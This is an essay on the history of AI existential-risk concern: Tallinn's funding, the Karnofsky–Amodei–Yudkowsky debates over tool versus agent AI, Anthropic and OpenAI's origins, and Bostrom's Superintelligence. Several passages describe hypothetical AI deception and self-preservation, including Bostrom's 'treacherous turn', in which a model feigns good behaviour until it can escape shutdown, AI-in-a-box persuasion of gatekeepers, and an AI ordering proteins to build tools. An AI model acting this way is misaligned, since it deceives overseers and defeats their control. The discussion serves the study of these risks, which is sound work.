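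By 2026, Tallinn's example was a company that gradually replaces its staff with AI because its competitors are doing the same. It finally replaces its chief executive too, and goes on developing AI with no people left. As more of the economy works this way, data centres compete with farms for land, and the farms lose because machines don't need food. This scenario doesn't depend on one machine leaping ahead of the rest, so it avoids Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky. But it also gives people many chances to stop. Tallinn accepts this and points to human cloning, which the world has mostly left alone even though companies could probably have made it profitable.

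### An engineer's reputation

Unlike Yudkowsky, Tallinn had built software that hundreds of millions of people used. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) recalled sharing a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Price asked what he was working on, and Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer.

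Price already knew about the intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with "their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". He was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he knew the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had long warned about dangerous technology, and he decided to introduce Tallinn to him. When Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, his colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand because Skype had put them in touch with distant grandchildren. In 2012 Price, Rees and Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Tallinn contributed close to $200,000 to start it.

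Price had heard the argument before, but he took it seriously once Tallinn, a practical man, believed it. That is a reasonable way to decide what deserves attention, but Tallinn's skill at building Skype is little evidence that the argument about superintelligence is right. Tallinn said in 2018 that his career had given him a kind of brand, which he lent to arguments he thought were true but people wouldn't otherwise take seriously. An early attempt to do this was a 2011 call with the charity evaluator GiveWell.

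Price wrote that he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, and he made his own argument. Humans owe their success as a species to their intelligence, he argued, but its level and form result from biological accidents, such as the size of a birth canal and the energy a body can spare. Technology will probably escape those limits, and then intelligence, which has kept human life roughly stable for thousands of years, will no longer be fixed. His argument doesn't require a machine to improve itself quickly.

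Price answered people who said computers will never really think by arguing that what matters is whether computers can control the world around them better than people can. An automated furniture factory could be dangerous without being able to do philosophy. He also asked the doubters how advanced an animal they thought a machine could match, such as a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, they had to name the next thing that biology did and a machine couldn't, and Price had no idea what that might be.

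The Cambridge centre also studied climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some of the scholars Price met thought these were more urgent than AI, and a zoologist who worried about designer bacteria found the danger from AI rather far-fetched. Tallinn saw the other subjects partly as a way to interest people in AI risk. He told Popular Science in 2018 that they were "really just gateway drugs", because people would come for climate change and stay for AI. He has since become more direct. On Manifold in 2026 he sided with those who think campaigners should say what they are actually worried about, rather than hope that work on a more popular problem will solve it.

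A couple of years after the Cambridge centre, Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in the United States. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their most advanced experiments for six months, and none did. He also kept giving to researchers, and in 2018 he was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches. He had given more than $310,000 to Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He half-joked that he should give faster because the human economy might not survive human-level AI, so there was no point in still having money when it arrived. Later he backed the team that revived LessWrong and the team's conference centre in Berkeley, Lighthaven.

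### Owning part of the danger

Tallinn invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and he told Manifold in 2026 that he had led Anthropic's first funding round. People often ask why he invests in companies he fears. He gave his fullest answer in a 2021 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*.

Part of the influence came through Tallinn's access to AI companies. He joked that he invested in them so he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, and added that he had actually done this. A small stake let him introduce people who were building AI to people who were worried about it, and he often found the engineers more concerned than their bosses.

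Tallinn had a different argument for larger investments. He said the companies would get their money anyway, so it mattered who provided it. A venture capital firm invests on behalf of others, such as pension funds, who can sue it if it puts anything ahead of profit, while someone who invests his own fortune is free to lose it. If a founder wants to turn down a military contract, or to stop, it helps if the shareholders can afford to agree. Tallinn therefore tried to push out what he called "profit maximizing money" and bring in other investors who were as free as he was.

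This argument is strongest for a company with more offers than it can accept. It is weaker at the start, when a company may have only one willing backer, as DeepMind did. Tallinn invested later, after meeting Hassabis in about 2011. The argument is also weaker for whoever leads a round, because others often invest because the leader has. In an earlier Manifold interview, in spring 2024, Tallinn said that he tried not to speed companies up and so was "always like a small investor". That is hard to reconcile with leading Anthropic's first round. A leader's share can be small, but his money still helps the company start.

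Owning shares in Anthropic didn't give Tallinn much control over it either. Hsu asked him in 2024 whether he went to the company's offices and told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop. Tallinn said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work. He had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict with his work for the Future of Life Institute. When the company held back a powerful model called Mythos in April 2026, he was pleased but said he had played no direct part. As Anthropic grew, each investor had less influence, and events moved too fast to follow from Estonia.

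His confidence in the laboratories has fallen too. In 2019 he told Palladium that he could vouch for the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he thought OpenAI was better placed because its founders had cared about safety from the start. By 2026 he described OpenAI as probably "mostly a Sam show", meaning that it was run by Sam Altman, whom he hadn't spoken to for about two years. He believed many company leaders were sincere about the danger, but he noticed that saying so also helped them to hire, because talented engineers know that AI could get out of hand and are reluctant to work for someone who denies it.

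Tallinn also came to doubt the research he had paid for. In 2024 he called AI safety a "double-edged sword", because laboratories use almost every advance in understanding AI to make it more capable. He was moving his money from research towards laws and limits on hardware, and he called the most advanced training experiments "completely reckless". Two years later he said people could be fairly sure of having an effect, but much less sure whether it would be good or bad.

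The race between AI companies is the hardest case for Tallinn, because he led Anthropic's first funding round. He told Manifold in 2026 that Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to make AI safe. Tallinn said the plan failed when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, Musk's company xAI and others, and that no company could now slow down alone without dropping out. By funding Anthropic, he may have helped create the race he wants to end. He would presumably reply that its founders would have found the money elsewhere, and he may be right.

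Ten days after Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reported that Tallinn's investment in the company had made him a billionaire. He now has far more profit to give up than in 2021, when he said an investor like him could do so.

Unlike Thiel, Tallinn has not turned against Yudkowsky. In 2026 he said that Yudkowsky had introduced him to AI risk and, unfortunately, had never been completely wrong about anything. But he enjoys the work less than he used to. For the first ten years he talked to philosophers about minds and watched small, unusual companies make surprising progress. Now he talks to politicians, and says he would be happier dancing and writing software if AI weren't a problem.

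### Other founders

"Staring into the Singularity" mattered to George Hotz as well as Tallinn. In July 2023 Hotz, who started the driver-assistance company comma.ai, put a later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), on a list of "Five links that shaped how I think". This doesn't show that he came to fear AI, since someone who read only this essay, and not the posts that followed, could easily have come away wanting to build AI.

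Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is closer to Tallinn's position. He also invested early in Anthropic, and he says he did it to promote safety. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from the day Anthropic's shares began trading that describes him as worried that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. His worry is not evidence that he got it from Yudkowsky's essays, because by the time Anthropic was raising money, an investor could have picked up the same concern from many other people, including Tallinn.

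## Why did Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei doubt the argument in 2011, and what changed?

Jaan Tallinn tried early on to use his reputation to win support for Yudkowsky's cause from Holden Karnofsky, who had founded the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. GiveWell looked for charities with strong evidence that they did good, and donors kept asking Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute. He liked discussing the Institute's ideas but didn't think it deserved donors' money. Dario Amodei, a young biophysicist who joined the conversation, was doubtful too. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Karnofsky went on to help lead Open Philanthropy, which later funded the Institute, by then renamed MIRI. The two men's doubts are unusually well documented because GiveWell and MIRI published the conversations.

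### A call with Tallinn

In a February 2011 interview that GiveWell (2011) published, Karnofsky asked representatives of the Institute who endorsed it. They named Thiel and Tallinn, and said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone who could rebut their ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind.

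The three men spoke on 10 May 2011, and Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email until 24 June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the record of the call, so it is tidier than the conversation was, but the emails appear much as they wrote them.

Karnofsky first asked what the Institute had produced that would make AI safer. Tallinn thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem, but he also wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut a machine down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn accepted that it might be too early. But he put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure whether or not the time is right.

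Karnofsky's argument was about the order in which inventions would come, not how soon AGI would arrive. When Tallinn later gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, Karnofsky found that reasonable. But he expected people working with computers to surpass unaided people at any mental task, including thinking about AI safety, before computers could do it alone. So by the time anyone could build AGI, someone would have tools that could quickly redo everything the Institute had done. He imagined a "philosopher AI" that was superhuman at philosophy and nothing else. Tallinn replied that nobody should assume such a tool would turn up, and that the developers of narrow AI he had met seldom thought about safety.

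Amodei had a different doubt, which was that Tallinn's comparison of the Institute's work to defusing a bomb might be "completely off". He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what people expected, and the obvious way to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs are unlikely to come up with anything useful to a bomb squad.

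Tallinn answered that human intelligence had already transformed the planet in 100,000 years. He couldn't imagine humans building machines as far above humans as humans are above insects without everything changing, so he thought it was up to the doubters to show that the Institute's work was useless. Tallinn gave a good reason to expect danger, but he didn't answer Amodei's question of whether anyone understood the danger well enough to reduce it.

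### An AI that works like a map

Most of the emails were about whether a powerful AI has to act at all. Karnofsky pointed to Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car. He thought an AGI could work in the same way:

1. It works out what the user wants.
2. It goes through a list of possible actions and predicts the result of each from a fixed set of data.
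3. It scores the results by how well they fit what the user wants.
4. It shows the user the best action, with an explanation, and stops.

Only the prediction step would need abilities that people and computers didn't already have. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", in which a machine becomes superhuman at prediction without ever improving itself. Tallinn had spent a year reading Yudkowsky but few of his critics, which may explain why he had missed it.

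Tallinn soon objected that the prediction step itself might be dangerous, because a machine facing a very hard question might try to get more computing power to answer it. Karnofsky saw prediction as an ordinary calculation that would not require the machine to act on the world. Tallinn also pointed out that anyone could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a short "master" program that repeatedly requests the best action and carries it out. His example was a program that requests what to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He added that if several groups had such machines, each would be under pressure to stop waiting for human approval.

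Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He thought the machine he had in mind could still do harm, since it would help its owner get whatever they wanted. He was more afraid of a person using it to take over the world than of a runaway paperclip maker, and he doubted that such a person would bother with research on friendliness.

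They also disagreed about how people would build AGI. Karnofsky thought programmers would first have to understand how humans make predictions, then run the same method on better hardware. A program can learn chess by trial and error because its makers know the rules, but he thought it would need a perfect simulation of the whole world to learn general intelligence that way. Tallinn expected a long, messy software project whose developers would use early versions of the AI to help write later ones.

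Near the end, Tallinn tried to put Karnofsky's view into numbers. He understood Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that three things were all true: the first AGI would work like the map program, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. If the three are independent, each must be about 99.7% likely for all three to be 99% likely. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10% because there were so many conditions, and probably less than 1% after considering the other evidence.

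Karnofsky said this wasn't quite his position. He thought narrow AI would most likely overtake the Institute's work before anyone built AGI, and he saw a strong chance that the whole conversation would seem silly in 50 years. He added that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions, and he thought the Institute's scenario was the one that needed a long list of doubtful things to be true. Multiplying probabilities couldn't settle this, because the two men disagreed about which scenario to treat as normal. Karnofsky concluded that they differed more over philosophy and how people would behave than over computer science.

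### How the 2011 arguments have held up

As Karnofsky predicted, the first widely used general AI systems were chatbots, which answered questions and left people to decide what to do. But he was wrong that nobody would be tempted to connect such systems to the world. Companies now sell AI agents that write and run software, use websites and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents are fairly close to Tallinn's adviser with a master program.

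Tallinn was also right that developers would use AI to build AI. In 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies, although four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line. But the sudden self-improvement that Tallinn feared in 2011 has not happened. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. Kahn (2026) discussed that essay in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

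Neither Karnofsky nor Amodei foresaw the method developers would use to build AI. Developers trained large neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells, to predict human writing, then used trial and error to make the networks better at particular tasks. They did this without working out how people think and writing it down as a program, and they did not need a perfect simulation of the world.

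Karnofsky's claim that early safety work would be useless has held up better than his reason for it, which was that a philosopher AI would make the work unnecessary. No AI had done that by 2024, but MIRI had turned from technical research to policy and public outreach. One reader who commented on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change because they thought AI was advancing so fast that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time.

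Amodei still holds a version of his 2011 doubt. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that the classic argument for catastrophe rests on a hidden assumption that an AI will pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* objected that the argument's proponents had carefully argued for this rather than assumed it. The evidence so far favours Amodei, since today's models take on all sorts of tasks and don't behave much like an AI with a single goal, but the classic argument was always about much more capable machines.

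### "Tool" and "agent"

In May 2012, a year after the call, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would see it. He advised people not to donate to the Institute. The map program was now the basis of one of his three main objections. He called such a system a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, and complained that the Institute assumed, without saying why, that AGI would be an agent.

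Karnofsky gave probabilities for his other two objections. First, he imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that it was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the argument. He thought it more than 90% likely that switching the system on would still end as badly as switching on an unfriendly one. By the Institute's own reasoning, a small mistake could be fatal, and nobody would have been able to test the theory first. Second, he thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant, which was close to what Amodei had said on the phone.

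The first number applies only if somebody switches on that particular machine, and the second is about whether an idea will be useful, so neither is an estimate of extinction risk. In one respect Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the Institute, because he thought its plan would probably kill everyone even if it went well. He concluded that the Institute's work would increase the risk, if it had any effect.

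Karnofsky also criticised the Institute itself. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It had few impressive supporters, and he suspected that Thiel, one of the best known, mainly wanted faster innovation and didn't share its views. Thiel's talk at the Oxford Union more than a decade later supported this suspicion. Karnofsky thought donors would do more for the Institute's mission by withholding their money.

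Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, conceded a good deal in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He said that when he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky was less accommodating, replying that calling an AI a tool makes it sound safer, but that the mathematics is not much easier to get right.

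A systems administrator made the best prediction in the comments, based on what usually happened to programs at work. Once a program answered a question reliably, the administrator let it act on the answer with as little human involvement as possible. Programs that answered questions therefore became tools, and then agents. This explains the later history of chatbots better than anything Karnofsky, Tallinn or Yudkowsky had suggested, because it requires only that people want to save themselves work, not that a machine has a power-hungry owner or goals of its own.

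### The conversation of October 2013

The doubters stayed in touch with one another and with MIRI. In December 2012 GiveWell (2012) wrote up a conversation with a group that included Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page transcript. Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was.

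Yudkowsky asked them to imagine an AI whose programmers think its goal is to make people happy, because they have seen it make people smile thousands of times. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in tiny smiling faces. Amodei thought this would be a very strange design, because the machine would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, yet its goal would be absurdly crude. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could distinguish smiles from happiness perfectly well, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal because they had seen only its behaviour.

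Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail first, because they misunderstood the world. Yudkowsky agreed that false beliefs get corrected, since they lead to failed predictions. But he argued that a wrong goal doesn't cause failed predictions, so the machine would have no reason to change it. This is probably his best answer to the hope that an AI that works will naturally be safe. It shows only that a machine wouldn't correct a wrong goal by itself, not that training will produce one.

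They went back to the AI that only answers questions, which Amodei and Steinhardt thought people could plausibly build. Amodei said its users could always switch it off. Yudkowsky imagined the users asking the machine, before doing so, what would happen if they switched it off, and the machine replying that microscopic robots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said he would still switch it off unless he had very good reason to trust it. Yudkowsky thought that a question-answerer without goals might be possible, but that it would take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI. Programs that answer questions in ordinary English were in wide use within ten years. Amodei and Steinhardt were right that people could build something like this, although the programs soon did more than answer questions.

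Amodei thought the "linchpin" of the disagreement was transparency, or how well people can see what happens inside an AI. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. But he expected developers to look first for methods that worked and only later for explanations of why. He was right about this but wrong about which methods would work. He said neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Almost all advanced AI is now based on neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to read.

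Nobody seems to have changed his mind that day. Karnofsky met MIRI again in January 2014. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* lists this as at least their fourth published conversation.

### What moved Karnofsky

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real. He explained why in September 2016, briefly in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

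The most important change was in how Karnofsky interpreted the silence of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any subject this important would have experts, and that if they didn't support the Institute, they must have strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. His best guess was that these concerned the distinction between tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking silly if they discussed it, and didn't necessarily have a reason to dismiss it.

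The reception of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* tested Karnofsky's assumption. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and none of those he read used his argument about tools. After a conference on AI safety in early 2015, he decided that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

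Karnofsky changed his mind because he had been relying on other people's judgement and found he had misread it, not because he heard a new argument. He had known the main one since 2007. His correction was reasonable, but he wasn't entirely consistent. He had learned that the experts' silence was weak evidence that MIRI was wrong, yet he still counted their silence about tools as evidence against his own idea.

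Progress in machine learning also helped change Karnofsky's mind. He had assumed that programmers could see how an AI reached its conclusions and that a tool would be easier to build than an agent. Deep learning made him doubt the first assumption, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, made him doubt both. Through personal contact, he had also come to think better of the effective altruists making the case, and MIRI had improved as an organisation. But he considered all of this less important than his discovery about the experts.

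Karnofsky then had money to act on his new view through Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. In 2015 it helped pay for a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute. In 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy and a larger "bet" than its other causes. As Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* notes, Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI. It gave millions to MIRI too, which Karnofsky had once told donors to avoid.

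### Amodei becomes a founder

Amodei's change of mind is harder to follow, because his explanation is much shorter and was written many years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. He quickly saw serious risks as well, and by 2016 he was working on them.

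If Amodei's account is right, progress in machine learning brought him into AI, and at first the hope of curing diseases mattered more to him than the fear of catastrophe. But he had been arguing about the danger with Tallinn, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky for years before he joined the field. Those conversations did not persuade him at the time, though they may have made him quicker to recognise the risks later. His account, which is also a chief executive's defence of his company, is not enough to establish whether they did.

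Amodei worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and then at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In March 2025, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* introduced him as Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder.

His November 2026 essay begins with the reasoning behind Anthropic. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and he thinks the right choices can make it "very small". He also thinks a careful company can change its rivals, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.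 He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

Amodei's current views partly resemble those he held in 2011. He thought then that nobody knew enough about AI to make it safe, and Anthropic's approach is to learn about AI by building and studying it. He still thinks control depends partly on how well people can see inside a model. But one of the five principles he now proposes for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which was central to Tallinn's fears in 2011.

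Amodei also wants governments to be able to slow the most advanced development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

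Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that careful work will make AI safe. Amodei does promise, in a parenthesis, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say there what evidence would convince him.

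## How did the concern reach Elon Musk and Sam Altman?

Amodei and Karnofsky came to the subject through long arguments with Yudkowsky and his allies, but Elon Musk and Sam Altman mostly picked up the concern second-hand. Musk runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, and in 2014 Altman took over Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises new companies. Musk discussed the danger with Demis Hassabis, and he and Altman both read a book by Nick Bostrom. In December 2015 Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with a group of researchers and engineers. Each has since given a short account of why. Many of their emails from the time came out in a lawsuit between them, and they only partly support these accounts.

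### Lunch at SpaceX

Musk met Hassabis in 2012 at an event held by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Hassabis then visited SpaceX, where Musk explained over lunch that he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that a rogue AI could follow people there.

Nobody seems to have recorded this conversation between Musk and Hassabis at the time, and later accounts disagree about who brought up AI. Maureen Dowd wrote in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Musk did, as one of his reasons for going to Mars. Metz and colleagues, and Walter Isaacson in his 2023 biography of Musk, wrote that Hassabis added AI to Musk's list of dangers and that Musk fell silent. If Dowd is right, Musk was already worried about AI, and Hassabis only undermined his plan to escape to Mars. If the others are right, the worry probably reached Musk from Yudkowsky through Shane Legg and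 then Hassabis.

Musk's reason for investing in DeepMind is better documented. In June 2014, five months after Google bought the company, he told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. He thought the technology could be dangerous, and mentioned the *Terminator* films. He also cared who owned the technology. According to Isaacson, Musk and Luke Nosek of Founders Fund had tried to stop the sale to Google, and spent an hour on Skype in a closet at a Los Angeles party trying to talk Hassabis out of it.

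### What Bostrom's book took and what it added

In early August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like "summoning the demon". These public statements from the time leave little doubt that the book mattered to him, although he had invested in DeepMind before it came out.

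Bostrom and Yudkowsky had known each other since the Extropian mailing list, and it is often hard to tell which of them had an idea first. Bostrom had written about the paperclip machine in 2003, for example. But the book has some clear debts to Yudkowsky:

- Yudkowsky had argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein looks huge to people but is tiny on a scale that includes every possible mind, so a machine might cross it almost unnoticed.
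- Bostrom borrows a scenario in which an AI with only an internet connection emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the results, which gives it its first microscopic tools.
- When Bostrom asks what goal a superintelligence should have, he discusses at length a proposal that Yudkowsky published in 2004, "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

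Bostrom contributed partly by giving the argument precise terms. He called Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence doesn't bring humane goals the "orthogonality thesis". He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise switch it off, and stops once it is strong enough not to need their approval. If a machine could do this, years of good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of safety, because a hostile machine would behave the same way as a friendly one.

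Bostrom also gave a more general model of how fast a machine might improve. In it, intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. If the machine does most of the work itself, the effort is proportional to *I*.

- If the difficulty stays constant, *I* grows exponentially and each doubling takes as long as the last.
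- If the difficulty falls in proportion as *I* rises, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay.
- If the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, the effort and the difficulty cancel out and intelligence only grows in a straight line.

Much of Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky is about which of these cases is closest to the truth. Bostrom gave reasons to think the difficulty might be low around the human level, but had no measurements of it. He also spent more time than Yudkowsky on other possibilities, such as copying human brains into computers, or a world with many superintelligences.

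Bostrom's book was read well beyond the blogs. Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI, reviewed it favourably for an academic journal in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). Goertzel (2015), in an article also called *Superintelligence*, compared Bostrom's ideas with Yudkowsky's and took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation, perhaps with only a small group of government-approved researchers allowed to work on advanced AI. Critics also treated the book as the standard statement of the case. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski described it as a synthesis of the "alarmist view of AI" in *Superintelligence*, a sceptical talk on Idle Words. LessWrong members worked through the book week by week in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, using a guide from MIRI, which suggests that Yudkowsky's institute was happy for the book to represent its views.

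AI researchers were harder to convince than businessmen. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent researchers found his views implausible or a distraction, partly because AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, by contrast, told an audience in China that he couldn't understand how people failed to see "what a huge challenge this is". Gates and Musk had no particular expertise in AI research, so their support is little evidence that Bostrom was right, but they had money and were used to betting on things that specialists thought premature.

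### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, brought the two groups together at a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The attendees included Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Stuart Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who later became OpenAI's chief scientist. The organisers kept journalists out so that scientists could speak freely about a subject many of them found embarrassing.

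Afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which thousands of people signed. The letter referred to avoiding "pitfalls" and did not mention extinction, so a researcher could sign it without accepting Yudkowsky's argument. On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, about six times what Thiel's foundation had given the Singularity Institute over more than a decade. When the institute announced the first 37 grants that July, most of the money went to university researchers, and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, received only $250,000.

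The claim in some accounts that OpenAI originated at this conference is doubtful, because Altman wasn't there and the earliest proposal for the laboratory in the released emails is one he sent in May. Musk's first large gift after Puerto Rico went to safety research, and he had not yet backed a new company to build AI.

### What Altman wrote before OpenAI

Altman had studied computer science at Stanford and worked in its AI laboratory. His first notable public comment on AI was a short blog post called "AI", published in February 2014, a few weeks after Google bought DeepMind. A friend had asked him which trend people were overlooking, and he had said AI. He thought AI probably wouldn't work, as most new technologies don't, but that AGI would be the biggest development in the history of technology if it did. He was interested in whether a machine could be creative or want things, and he didn't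 warn of extinction.

Around this time Altman talked with Thiel about DeepMind. The two were close, and by June 2015 Altman described Thiel as "very involved" at Y Combinator. There is no record of how much Thiel told him about Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's funding.

On 25 February 2015, a year after the first post, Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear, but unlikely to kill everyone. The post contains all four steps of the community's argument. Altman wrote that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but can do far more. Progress might seem slow and then "go vertical", though he allowed that it might also be gradual. A machine wouldn't need to be evil to be a threat, since most goals could make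 use of resources that people are using. It might also get rid of people to protect itself, much as people wash their hands without hating bacteria.

Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic, and didn't name Yudkowsky. He also drew on his experience as a student, when he learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. But in the second part he referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments", the games Yudkowsky had played against human gatekeepers, as a reason to think that humans would always be the weak link in any safeguard.

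The acknowledgements are stronger evidence. Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two posts, including Amodei, whom he thanked "especially", Karnofsky, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. All three had been at the meeting with Yudkowsky in October 2013. Altman therefore knew people who had argued about Yudkowsky's ideas for years. Their effect on the posts is unknown. Amodei and Karnofsky had both been doubters, so their help doesn't mean Altman adopted MIRI's view.

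Another of the seven was Patrick Collison, who ran the payments company Stripe. Greg Brockman, Stripe's chief technology officer, had held a LessWrong reading group there before he left to help start OpenAI, so one of OpenAI's founders had read the rationalists directly. Holding the group doesn't mean he agreed with the essays, and LessWrong covered many subjects besides AI.

In an interview that Fortune (2025) reported, Altman recalled that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him, "because I was saying I wanted to start an AGI effort". His posts don't quite match this memory. In February 2014 he publicly wondered whether such an effort could work at all, and a year later he wanted regulation. He may have talked about starting one in private.

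### From regulation to a laboratory

In the second of the 2015 posts, Altman set out a plan for governments. He wanted regulators to watch for groups getting close to superhuman AI, and a person to approve each round of any software's self-improvement. He doubted such safeguards would stop anything except honest mistakes. He hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and wanted a lot of public money to go to groups that followed the rules.

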